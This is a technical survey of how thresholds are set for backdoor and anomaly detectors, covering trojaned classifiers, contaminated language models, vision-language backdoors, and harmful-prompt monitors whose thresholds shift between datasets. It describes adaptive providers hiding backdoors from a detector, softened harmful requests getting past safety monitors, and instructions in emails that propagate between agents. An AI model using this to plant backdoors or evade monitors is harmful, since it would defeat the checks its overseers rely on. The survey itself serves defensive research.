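(The printed column headings for the second experiment are in the wrong order. The counts here follow the order that reproduces most of the printed accuracies.)

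The paper summarises these results as a mean accuracy of 0.95 after one update and 0.89 in the "multi-step" setting, which adds only one more update. The accuracy figures don't show that the false rejection rate rose from 0% to 15% while the missed-fault rate fell from 11% to 7%. Lowering the threshold would have a similar effect.

Forty clean updates are too few to confirm the 0.1% target even in the first experiment, where zero rejections are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 7%. In the second, the true rate is probably between 6% and 30%, clearly above the target. Pasini and colleagues suggest repeating the clean runs when new clean data become available.

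### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

Instead of assuming a shape for the whole benign curve, a screener can assume one only for its upper tail. Extreme value theory provides a reason for this. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto curve:

P(score > u + y, given that score > u) = (1 + ξy/β)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

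Here β sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ gives a long tail and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite score. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential curve e<sup>−y/β</sup>. If a share ζ of benign scores lies above u, the threshold for a false rejection rate α is

t = u + (β/ξ) · [(ζ/α)<sup>ξ</sup> − 1]

With this method, α can be far below 1/n, but the threshold depends heavily on ξ, which the screener has to estimate from a few high scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 benign scores lie above u = 2, β is 0.4, and the target is one false rejection in 10,000. The standard error of ξ with 20 scores is about 0.2. The table shows the thresholds for three values of ξ within that margin, and the missed-fault rates if faulty scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

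| ξ | Threshold | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 0 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 78% |

All three curves could fit the 20 scores reasonably well, yet one screener would miss 5% of the faults and another would miss more than 75%.

Asadi measured how well the guarantees for such thresholds hold on seven public datasets, none of them about AI models. The anomaly score was high for points that were unlikely under a mixture of normal distributions fitted to benign data.

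| Dataset | Measurements | False rejections, target 1% | Missed faults | False rejections, target 0.1% | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.96% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Email traffic | 3 | 1.06% | 32% | 0.07% | 33% |
| Mammograms | 6 | 1.08% | 66% | 0.16% | 80% |
| Space shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 1% | 0.09% | 4% |
| Pen strokes | 16 | 1.12% | 81% | 0.16% | 99% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 39% | 0.38% | 49% |
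| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 85% | 1.21% | 99% |

With up to 16 measurements, the achieved rates are close to a 1% target and mostly close to a 0.1% target. With 64 measurements, they are 4 times too high for the 1% target and 12 times too high for the 0.1% target.

Asadi attributes the failures to the difficulty of modelling benign data with many measurements. A related cause may be that Asadi set the thresholds using the same benign points used to fit the model, and those points tend to look more normal than new ones.

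All the targets were high enough for the rank rule to work, since each dataset had about 3,000 or more benign training points. Asadi did not test rates below 1/n, which are the main reason to use extreme value theory. Testing them would take many more benign examples than the screener used for calibration, and anyone who had that many could calibrate on them directly.

### Comparing the classes of one model

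A screener with no other models for comparison can look for an outlier among the suspect model's own classes. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign most images to that class. If the model has a backdoor that leads to one class, a very small patch should be enough for that class.

The mean and standard deviation are a poor way to find the odd class because that class affects both. Suppose that the patch sizes for ten classes are 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110, 113 and 20. The last one is unusual, but it lowers the mean to 95.6 and raises the standard deviation to 25.7, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. None of K values can lie more than √(K−1) standard deviations from their mean, so with ten classes the limit is 3, and a rule that requires more than 3 would never reject anything.

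Neural Cleanse uses medians, which one extreme value hardly moves. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their own median, and the anomaly index of a class is

|patch size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal curve. In the example, the median is 103 and the MAD is 5, so the unusual class has an index of 11. Neural Cleanse rejects a model if any class has a patch smaller than the median and an index above 2.

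That cut-off causes many false rejections. If the unusual patch had a size of 85 instead of 20, its index would still be 2.4, although a patch of 85 is not much smaller than one of 95. On a normal curve, 2.3% of values lie far enough below the centre to fail the cut-off, but the screener checks every class and rejects the model if any of them fails. If the classes are independent and the centre and spread are known, the chance of rejecting a clean model with K classes is 1 − 0.977<sup>K</sup>, which is 17% for 8 classes, 21% for 10 and 63% for 43.

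Pasini and colleagues compared MIST with Neural Cleanse, which rejected 12 of their 40 clean models: 1 of 10 for faces (8 classes), 3 of 10 and 1 of 10 for the two datasets with ten classes, and 7 of 10 for traffic signs (43 classes). The formula predicts 12.1 rejections in total. The agreement is partly luck, especially as Pasini and colleagues do not give the cut-off they used, but the formula does predict a high figure for traffic signs. Neural Cleanse also missed 42% of the trojaned models, and a higher cut-off could not have reduced that share.

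Neural Cleanse rejected 20% to 40% of benign models in the comparison published with CBD, the detector that calibrates on shadow models. One dataset in that comparison had 43 classes, for which the formula predicts a rejection rate above 40%, so the classes can't be quite as independent or as normally distributed as it assumes. The false rejection rate was still far above 2.3% in both comparisons. Under the formula's assumptions, a screener who wants a 5% rate for the whole model needs a cut-off of about 2.6 with ten classes and 3.0 with 43.

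#### A test that allows for the number of classes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, build this correction into the test. For every ordered pair of classes, the screener finds the smallest change that can be added to images of the first class to make the model assign most of them to the second. Ten classes give 90 pairs. Each pair's score is the reciprocal of the size of the change, so a backdoor produces a very high score.

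The screener then fits a Gamma curve, a standard curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the scores of normal pairs. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most K−1 pairs, so the screener leaves out the K−1 highest scores. Some of these may be normal, however, and a curve fitted as if no normal pair could score that high would be too narrow. The fit therefore takes into account that the remaining scores are only those below a cut-off. If G is the fitted curve's cumulative distribution function and r<sub>max</sub> the highest score of all, the p-value is

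p = 1 − G(r<sub>max</sub>)<sup>K(K−1)</sup>

This is the probability that the highest of K(K−1) independent normal scores would be at least r<sub>max</sub>. Rejecting the model when p is below 0.05 should give a false rejection rate of 5% without calibrating on any other model.

With ten classes, p falls below 0.05 only if r<sub>max</sub> is in the top 0.06% of the Gamma curve. The screener must estimate that part of the tail from 81 scores, so a small error in the curve's shape can greatly change the false rejection rate. Pairs of classes that the model already confuses also cause problems, because a small change is enough to switch between them. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the size of the change equivalent to the existing confusion and adding it.

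Such a p-value can be misleading when it is calculated for the highest of several scores. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe their entry for a backdoor detection contest, which fits an exponential curve to all the class scores except the highest and rejects the model if the highest has a p-value below 0.08. This p-value treats the highest score as if it had been picked at random. If the scores of a clean model with ten classes followed an exponential curve, at least one of them would have a p-value below 0.08 in 57% of cases.

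Nafisi and colleagues chose the exponential curve because it separated clean models from backdoored ones better than the other curves they tried. The test therefore relies on fault examples, and 0.08 is a setting that worked rather than a false rejection rate. The entry came second with an accuracy of 78%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were clean models wrongly rejected and how many were backdoored models missed.

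#### When normal classes are uneven

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) screens classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It also searches for a trigger for every class. A class scores high if its trigger works often and was easy to find. The classifier is rejected if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

The detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. It rejected 1 of 10 clean models, a false rejection rate of 10%, and missed 2 of 40 backdoored ones, a missed-fault rate of 5%. Jindal and colleagues also write that the method detects 94% of poisoned models, but 94% is the accuracy over clean and poisoned models together.

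A false rejection rate of 10% is surprisingly low for this rule. Most of the models had 50 candidate classes. If the scores of those classes followed a normal curve, the highest would be more than two standard deviations above the mean in about 68% of clean models. The scores must have had a shorter upper tail than a normal curve, and a screener can't count on that with other models.

All three errors occurred on datasets with classes that were hard for the model to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. Within-model tests assume that the classes of a good model are about equally hard to attack, but in some good models the difficulty naturally varies between classes. The opposite problem, a missed fault, arises if an attacker plants backdoors that lead to most of the classes, because the median is then typical of the backdoored classes and none of them looks unusual.

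### A false rejection rate known from the design

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about benign scores by putting the randomness into the test itself. The fault it tests for is contamination, which occurs when somebody trains a language model on the questions of a public benchmark and would inflate the model's results. The benchmark's owner prepares for this before publishing the questions.

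The benchmark's owner invents B trigger phrases, picks one of K possible answers at random for each, and adds questions that contain the phrase and mark that answer as correct. A model that trains on the published benchmark learns these backdoors. In one demonstration, a version of Llama 2 gave the planted answer to 9.2% of such questions before training on the benchmark and to 97.5% after one pass.

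To screen a model, the owner finds the answer it gives most often for each trigger and counts how many of these match the planted answers. A clean model has had no contact with the random choices, so each trigger matches with probability exactly 1/K. This is true even if the model always chooses option A when it is unsure. The false rejection rate for a threshold of τ matches is therefore a binomial sum:

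P(at least τ matches) = Σ<sub>i=τ</sub><sup>B</sup> (B choose i) · (1/K)<sup>i</sup> · (1 − 1/K)<sup>B−i</sup>

With eight triggers and ten possible answers, the rates are as follows.

| Matches needed to reject | False rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.00007% |

The owner can choose a threshold from this table without testing any clean models. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, five clean language models had zero or one match out of eight, and the same models had seven or eight after training on the questions. On a dataset with free-text answers, catching all the contaminated models required a lower threshold of four matches out of six, which still has a false rejection rate of 0.13%.

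The rate is an average over the owner's random choices, which are fixed once the benchmark is public. Clean models with the same response patterns will tend to match the planted answers on the same triggers, so an unlucky set of planted answers could cause many false rejections at once, although this is extremely unlikely with a threshold of seven.

Cheng and colleagues can calculate the exact false rejection rate because they planted the fault's signature themselves. Someone screening for an attacker's backdoor has no known signature to look for. Even for *DyePack*, the formula doesn't give the missed-fault rate, which depends on how reliably a contaminated model reproduces the planted answers.

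### Why benign examples can't bound the missed-fault rate

Suppose a screener knows the benign curve exactly and sets the threshold at 2.33 to reject 1% of benign candidates. If faulty scores follow a normal curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the screener misses 0.4% of faults. If their mean is 2, as in the running example, it misses 63%. If faulty candidates score exactly like benign ones, it misses 99%. The benign scores are the same in all three cases, so the screener cannot use them to tell which case is real.

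In the worst case, the missed-fault rate is 100%, because for any rule, an attacker could in principle produce only faults that the rule accepts. More benign examples or a better score therefore can't guarantee a lower rate across all possible faults.

A screener can still guarantee a maximum miss rate for faults that meet a stated condition. For example, a threshold of 2.33 misses less than 5% of faults if their scores have a mean of at least 4 and a standard deviation of 1. CBD's guarantee is also conditional, since it covers triggers only up to a certain size. Because the condition is about faults, it has to be supported by evidence other than benign scores.

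*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, by Xian and colleagues (2023), treats the two error rates separately in this way. The framework screens the inputs of a backdoored model and uses clean inputs to guarantee a false rejection rate. Xian and colleagues also derive the most powerful rule, which misses the fewest faults at that rate, but only for classical statistical settings. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, any such derivation needs p₁, so it requires assumptions about how clean inputs are distributed and how a trigger changes them.

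A simple case shows how much that assumption is worth. Suppose that clean inputs produce activations x with a normal distribution, mean μ and covariance Σ, and that the trigger adds a fixed vector γ to them. The likelihood ratio then rises with

γᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

and the most powerful rule is a threshold on this quantity. It measures how far the activations have moved in the one direction that matters. A screener who doesn't know γ can use D², which treats every direction alike. The table compares the two rules at a false rejection rate of 1%, for a trigger that moves the activations by a Mahalanobis distance of 4.

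| Number of activations | Missed-fault rate, γ known | Missed-fault rate, γ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | about 42% |
| 64 | 5% | about 83% |

Both rules give the same guarantee about false rejections. The rule based on D² misses many more faults because it adds up harmless variation in all the other directions, and language models have thousands of activations.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by using only a small part of the activations. They convert a language model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then group safe inputs into clusters and score a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster, measured on the features that are most often active. Fitting this score requires only safe inputs.

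Its AUROC for unsafe inputs was 0.937 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 0.762 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe inputs reached 0.972 on the Llama model and 0.982 on the Qwen model. The Qwen model's activations therefore separated safe from unsafe inputs almost perfectly, but in directions that the score built from safe inputs largely missed.

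## What can a few fault examples, real or artificial, add?

Testing a few faulty candidates can put an upper bound on the missed-fault rate, which benign examples alone can't do. Suppose a screener fixes a threshold, tests it on n faulty candidates and catches them all. If the true missed-fault rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. That probability is about 5% when m ≈ 3/n, so the screener can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

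| Faulty candidates tested | Upper limit on missed-fault rate, none missed | Upper limit, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that the tested faults are a random sample of the faults that will occur in use. Lelle's weight score, for example, caught all 30 backdoored adapters, which supports an upper limit of 10% on its missed-fault rate. But those adapters all had the same kind of trigger, so the limit doesn't apply to adapters with other backdoors.

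### Setting the threshold on fault scores

A screener can also use fault examples to set the threshold, by applying the rank rule to their scores and counting up from the lowest. If the threshold is just below the lowest of 59 fault scores, the screener can be 95% confident that the missed-fault rate is at most 5%. With 93 fault scores, the threshold can be just below the second-lowest for the same confidence and maximum rate.

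This caps the missed-fault rate but doesn't limit the false rejection rate. In the running example, a missed-fault rate of exactly 5% requires a threshold of 0.36, which rejects 36% of good candidates. A screener with only 59 fault examples has to be more cautious and will typically reject about 60%.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, calibrate on both benign and fault examples. The benign examples give the lowest threshold that keeps the false rejection rate within its target, and the fault examples give the highest threshold that keeps the missed-fault rate within its target. If the benign threshold is no higher than the fault threshold, any value between them meets both targets. With 95% confidence that each target is met, the screener can be at least 90% confident that both are.

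If the scores overlap too much, the benign threshold is higher than the fault threshold, and no single threshold can meet both targets. With 5% targets in the running example, the benign threshold is 1.64 and the fault threshold is 0.36. The screener can accept scores below 0.36, reject scores above 1.64 and send the rest to review, which would mean reviewing 31% of both the good and the faulty candidates. For screeners who can't review, PAC-Wrap loosens both targets by ten percentage points at a time until one threshold meets them. In the running example it would stop at 25% rather than 15%, because even the best single threshold leaves both error rates at about 16%.

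Li and colleagues tested this on three datasets, none of them about AI models. The detector had learned from a few labelled anomalies, and both targets started at 5%.

| Anomalies | Original false rejections | Originally missed | Loosened target | False rejections | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald people in celebrity photographs | 2.9% | 45.6% | 15% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| High earners in census records | 5.5% | 56.1% | 25% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
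| Clients who accept an offer by phone | 0% | 99.8% | 35% | 26.7% | 25.9% |

(The paper prints the two error rates the other way round, but its overall error rates only add up in this order.)

The original thresholds missed nearly half of the anomalies, or more. PAC-Wrap showed this and balanced the errors, but it couldn't reduce the overlap between scores, so it could give only weak guarantees.

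Li and colleagues also compared PAC-Wrap's thresholds with ones that keep error rates within target only on average over calibration sets. On images of handwritten digits with 5% targets, error rates exceeded the target for nearly half of 300 redrawn calibration sets with the average-based thresholds, and for fewer than 5% with PAC-Wrap's.

### Recovering fault scores by subtraction

A screener may have no labelled faults but plenty of unlabelled candidates, some of them faulty. Mechanistic anomaly detection as Jenner describes it, with trusted and untrusted inputs, is one example. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that clean examples and an unlabelled mixture are enough to estimate the missed-fault rate, provided the screener knows what share of the mixture is faulty.

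Let π be that share. At a given threshold, let A<sub>clean</sub> and A<sub>mix</sub> be the shares of the clean set and the mixture that the screener accepts, and let M be the missed-fault rate. The accepted part of the mixture consists of benign candidates and missed faults, so A<sub>mix</sub> = (1 − π) · A<sub>clean</sub> + π · M. Rearranging gives

M = [A<sub>mix</sub> − (1 − π) · A<sub>clean</sub>] / π

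Suppose the threshold in the running example is 1 and the mixture contains 1,000 candidates, 100 of them faulty. The screener accepts 84.1% of the clean set, so it should accept 757 of the 900 benign candidates in the mixture. It accepts 773 candidates in total. The extra 16 must be faults, so the missed-fault rate is 16%, although nobody knows which 16 candidates they are. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation at every observed score and choose the highest threshold at which M is within the target.

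The method is sensitive to chance because it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. The number of accepted candidates varies by about 13 from one mixture of 1,000 to the next by chance alone, nearly as much as the 16 faults. Liu and colleagues prove how many examples are enough. For a screener who aims for a missed-fault rate of 5% and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10%, that number is about 315,000 in each set if 10% of the mixture is faulty, and about 35 million if 1% is.

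Their experiments suggest that far fewer examples are enough, but with small sets and few faults the method still missed more faults than intended. A screener with a slow but reliable test could instead run it on about 300 candidates from the mixture. If 10% are faulty, this should yield about 30 labelled faults, enough to support a 10% limit on missed faults directly.

The method also works with an upper bound on π, but a loose bound causes many more good candidates to be wrongly rejected. The table shows this effect in the running example with unlimited data, a true fault share of 10% and a 5% target for missed faults.

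| Assumed fault share | Threshold | False rejection rate | True missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.22 | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 36% | 5% |
| 12% | −0.59 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 20% | −1.28 | 90% | 0.05% |

If the assumed share of faulty candidates is too low, the guarantee on missed faults no longer holds. Overstating it makes the screener count some accepted benign candidates as missed faults and lower the threshold to reject them. Liu and colleagues saw this on real data, where an overstatement of at most one percentage point raised the fault detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false rejection rate by 1 to 34 points.

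### When the share of faults is unknown

*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fault share from the data. It screens the inputs of backdoored text classifiers, using a clean calibration set and the unlabelled batch to be judged. It assumes that backdoored inputs never look very ordinary, so any input in the batch that looks more ordinary than 90% of the calibration set should be benign. A tenth of benign inputs fall in that range, so if 8% of the batch does, about 80% of the batch is benign and about 20% is backdoored.

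The screener then estimates the probability that an input with score w is benign:

(benign share of batch) · (density of clean scores at w) / (density of batch scores at w)

The method accepts inputs in order, from most to least likely to be benign, as long as the average fault probability among the accepted inputs stays within the target.

Hu and colleagues control what they call the false acceptance rate, which they define as the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored. This differs from the missed-fault rate, which is the share of backdoored inputs that are accepted. In their main experiments, 20% of inputs were backdoored and the target false acceptance rate was 10%. Out of 100 such inputs, a screener could accept all 80 clean ones and 8 of the 20 backdoored ones and still meet the target, with a missed-fault rate of 40%. If only 10% of inputs were backdoored, it could meet the target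 by accepting every input.

The tests covered two scores on three small language models, with three datasets and four kinds of trigger. For two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, the share of accepted inputs that were backdoored exceeded 10% in 13 of the 48 combinations but was never above 11.7%. Small excesses are expected because the guarantee applies only in the limit of very large sets.

One of these tests shows how much an unlabelled batch can add. The classifier detected toxic posts, and the trigger was an added sentence. The framework by Xian and colleagues, which sets its threshold on clean inputs alone, accepted almost every input, clean or backdoored. *SAFER* used the same activation score and rejected 3% of the clean inputs, and its published rates imply that it caught more than half of the backdoored ones. The score was informative, but the threshold set on clean inputs alone was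 too high to catch the backdoored inputs.

The assumption about ordinary-looking inputs matters because, if half of the backdoored inputs had exactly the same scores as clean ones, the screener would count them as benign and accept most of them. More data would not reveal the mistake, but an independent and correct value for π would, because the subtraction would then show that faults were missing from the rejected group.

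### Faults made by the screener

A screener who can train models can also make faulty ones. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and pays a company to train an image classifier on the authority's data, following a fixed recipe. The authority then checks whether the company added a semantic backdoor, which is triggered by a natural kind of image from outside the task. For example, pictures of fruit might make an animal classifier output "horse".

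The authority prepares its threshold in four steps.

1. It trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 poisoned ones. Each poisoned model learns to put one randomly chosen kind of foreign image into one randomly chosen class.
2. To measure the distance between two models, it shows both the same images and compares their logits, which are the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The distance for one image is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits, and the distance between the models is the standard deviation of this number over all the images.
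3. The anomaly score of a model is its median distance from the clean models.
4. The threshold is the one that maximises Youden's J, the share of faults caught minus the false rejection rate, over the authority's own models.

Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models against a threshold calibrated on the others. On CIFAR-10, with the ordinary test images, J was 0.86, so 2 of the 28 models fell on the wrong side of the threshold. J rose to 1.00 when the recipe required adversarial training, in which a model is trained on slightly altered images so that small changes don't mislead it. K-Arm, an existing detector that searches for small triggers, did no better than chance on the adversarially trained models, probably because semantic backdoors have no small trigger.

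A perfect result on 14 clean and 14 poisoned models only shows that each error rate is probably below 19%. The researchers also compared 100 distance measures on these same models, which favours whichever measure happened to fit them best. Their chosen measure did well on three other model architectures, with J between 0.86 and 1.00. On two other datasets, however, J with ordinary test images was only 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces.

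#### A provider who knows the test

Berta and colleagues then let the provider adapt. The provider first trains a clean model and then, starting from its weights, trains a poisoned one with a penalty for any difference between the two models' logits on clean images. This makes the poisoned model behave more like a clean one on the images that the authority would use. A heavier penalty hides the backdoor better but makes it work less often.

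The authority can respond by using the suspect model to generate images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from the real examples of that class. For a model that also classified fruit as "horse", this method produced fruit-like pictures. A poisoned model and a clean model give very different outputs for such pictures, even if the provider has made their outputs agree on horses.

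In the most realistic test, the suspects were 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned ones came from adaptive providers.

| Images used to measure distance | J, 28 reference models | J, 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the suspect model | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |

At a J of 0.72, the authority misjudges 7 of the 50 models. Using more than six times as many reference models helped much less than using better images. This matters because reference models take a lot of resources to train. Berta and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about a hundred times the resources needed to train one model, although the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret.

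Some rejections will have nothing to do with backdoors. A provider that cuts training short to save money may also produce a model far from the clean ones. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about that too.

### Classifiers trained on shadow models

In the mystery shopping study, the artificial faults only help to place a threshold on a distance. A screener can also use artificial faults to train a classifier. CBD used shadow models to learn how benign models score, but the classifier's training set also includes shadow models with backdoors. The classifier learns to separate clean models from backdoored ones, as the TrojAI weight-analysis pipeline did using statistics of a model's weights. The classifier's output is the new anomaly score, which still needs a threshold.

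Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) is a detector of this type that classifies a model by its outputs on a fixed set of images, which are learned together with the classifier. Berta and colleagues trained it on their 180 reference models and obtained a J of only 0.28 on the 50 suspects. The comparison puts ULP at a disadvantage, because it normally uses more than 1,000 models and assumes that the suspects have the same trigger as the training models. But someone looking for an unknown attacker's backdoor can't count on the triggers matching either.

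A classifier gains power by learning which differences between models or inputs matter, but it loses that power if the artificial faults it learns from differ from real ones. For example, the trigger discussed earlier moves the activations by a Mahalanobis distance of 4. If the screener learns the direction of this movement from artificial faults and is wrong by 60 degrees, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies, only half of the movement counts. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the missed-fault rate then rises from 5% to 63%. The missed-fault rate for a score that ignores direction is 42% with ten activations and 83% with 64, so even badly chosen artificial faults can be an improvement when there are many activations.

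### Does a threshold for one kind of fault work for another?

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a threshold that transfers well. The method screens vision-language models, which describe images in words. In a typical backdoor, the trigger makes the model write "dog" where it should write "person". Training on such examples raises the model's general tendency to write "dog", although the information in the picture is normally enough to prevent the mistake.

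The screener adds heavy noise to 100 clean images and changes how the model chooses words, so that its descriptions rely more on learned word patterns than on the images. It collects the words that appear in these descriptions but not in those produced with a method that suppresses the resulting errors. The collected words are varied in a clean model, but the attacker's word tends to dominate in a backdoored one. The anomaly score is the share of the most frequent word minus the share of the second most frequent.

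TCAP looks for anomalies in how a model divides its attention between the image and the text. Guo and colleagues chose its threshold, 0.023, on one vision-language model with one attack, BadNet, then used it unchanged on three models and six attacks. They calibrated several other detectors the same way. Each missed-fault rate in the table comes from 72 backdoored models, and the last row comes from 72 clean ones.

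| | HalluProbe | TCAP | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, missed | 1% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| VL-Trojan, missed | 6% | 10% | 42% | 65% |
| Color backdoor, missed | 15% | 56% | 75% | 78% |
| VLOOD, missed | 1% | 60% | 46% | 65% |
| BadToken, missed | 8% | 89% | 64% | 10% |
| MTAttack, missed | 6% | 14% | 72% | 8% |
| Clean models rejected | 7% | 15% | 17% | 18% |

If the researchers had tested only BadNet, all four detectors would have looked reliable. STRIP missed 2 of 72 BadNet models, which by the usual calculation puts its missed-fault rate for BadNet below 9% with 95% confidence. But with the same threshold, it missed 78% of models with the colour backdoor.

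HalluProbe's threshold probably transfers because its score measures a bias towards one word, which all six attacks produce. Guo and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each combination of model and attack, and the values ranged only from 0.018 to 0.027. For the colour backdoor they were 0.018 or 0.019, so the borrowed threshold was somewhat too high there. This may explain why HalluProbe missed more of those models than any others. The experiments mostly leave out clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker doesn't change the labels of the poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues expect these to need stronger amplification or a different defence.

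Berta and colleagues also found that thresholds usually still worked when the authority and the provider used different versions of the attack. With images generated from the suspect model, a threshold calibrated on ordinary poisoned models also worked for adaptive ones. But all of these attacks were semantic backdoors in models that followed the authority's recipe.

A guarantee about new kinds of attack depends on the number of kinds tested, just as the guarantee in factory inspection depended on the number of categories rather than photographs. Apart from BadNet, HalluProbe was tested on five kinds and missed at most 15% of each. Even if those five were a random sample of all kinds, up to 45% of other kinds could have a missed-fault rate above 15%, at 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee doesn't make sense against an adversary,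 because it assumes that future faults come from the same distribution as past ones. An attacker who learns which faults were used to calibrate the screener can design one that scores lower.

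## Why do thresholds fail when new candidates differ from the calibration examples?

A threshold set from benign examples guarantees a false rejection rate only if new benign candidates are exchangeable with those examples, so that a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. The screener rejects too many benign candidates if they tend to score higher than the examples did. If they tend to score lower, it rejects fewer than expected, but it may also miss more faults, because whatever lowered the benign scores may have lowered the faulty ones too.

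A small shift in benign scores can more than triple the false rejection rate. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 rejects 1% of benign candidates. If benign scores rise by 0.5, or half a standard deviation, the false rejection rate becomes 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.5), or 3.4%. The table shows the effect at other target rates.

| Target false rejection rate | Actual rate if benign scores rise by 0.5 | Actual rate if they fall by 0.5 |
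|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.02% |

When scores rise, stricter targets are exceeded by a larger factor. The same rise roughly doubles a 10% rate but multiplies a 0.1% rate by almost five, because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre.

More calibration examples of the old kind don't help, since they only locate the old threshold more precisely. A weaker guarantee still holds: the false rejection rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new benign scores. For a shift of 0.5 that distance is 0.20, so the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 21%, which is too high to be of much use.

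The problem may not show up in AUROC. If the scores of faulty candidates also rise by 0.5, AUROC stays at 0.92, even though the false rejection rate has more than tripled and the missed-fault rate has dropped from 63% to 43%.

### Candidates from a different source

A benign model can look unusual just because its training was different. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) screens fine-tuned language models without running them. Its detector subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. A backdoor should produce an unusually strong effect on the tokens of its trigger. The detector expresses each token's result in standard deviations from the average for pairs of clean models, and the highest value is the anomaly score. The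 threshold is the highest score among additional clean models.

Khilar originally measured false rejections only on models trained with the same settings. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The detector therefore rejected 2 of the 6 clean models in this test.

The subtraction probably explains why. Clean fine-tuned versions of one base model change in similar ways, so most of the change cancels when the detector subtracts one from another. A model trained at a low learning rate has changed less, so subtracting it leaves much of the other model's change. Khilar fixed the problem by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. The detector then rejected none of the 6 clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored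 ones. With only 6 clean models, though, zero rejections are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 39%.

A threshold set using prompts from one group of users can flag a larger share of prompts from another group. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 presumably harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, which Karne had filtered in the same way.

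The size of the calibration set can't explain this. With 10,000 examples, 90% of calibration sets would give an actual false rejection rate between 0.84% and 1.17%. The WildChat and LMSYS collections differ in several ways that might matter. For example, 46% of the WildChat prompts are in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain placeholders for deleted personal information.

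Raising the thresholds to correct the false rejection rate makes the monitors miss more harmful requests. Thresholds high enough to flag only 1% of LMSYS prompts flag just 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne tested both sets of thresholds on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Switching from the WildChat thresholds to the LMSYS ones raised the share that got past the monitor from 71% to 96% for Qwen3Guard and from 51% to 75% for WildGuard.

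### New templates for legitimate replies

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. An attacker can email instructions that the agent copies into its reply, which then affects the next agent that reads it. DonkeyRail measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with earlier emails and flags the reply if the overlap is high.

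Xiao had two language models, Luna and Sol, each write 192 legitimate replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. Depending on the user's request, a reply was an ordinary acknowledgement, or it quoted an email, paraphrased it or reused it as a template. The test set covered the same four tasks, but with new request templates and source emails in new formats.

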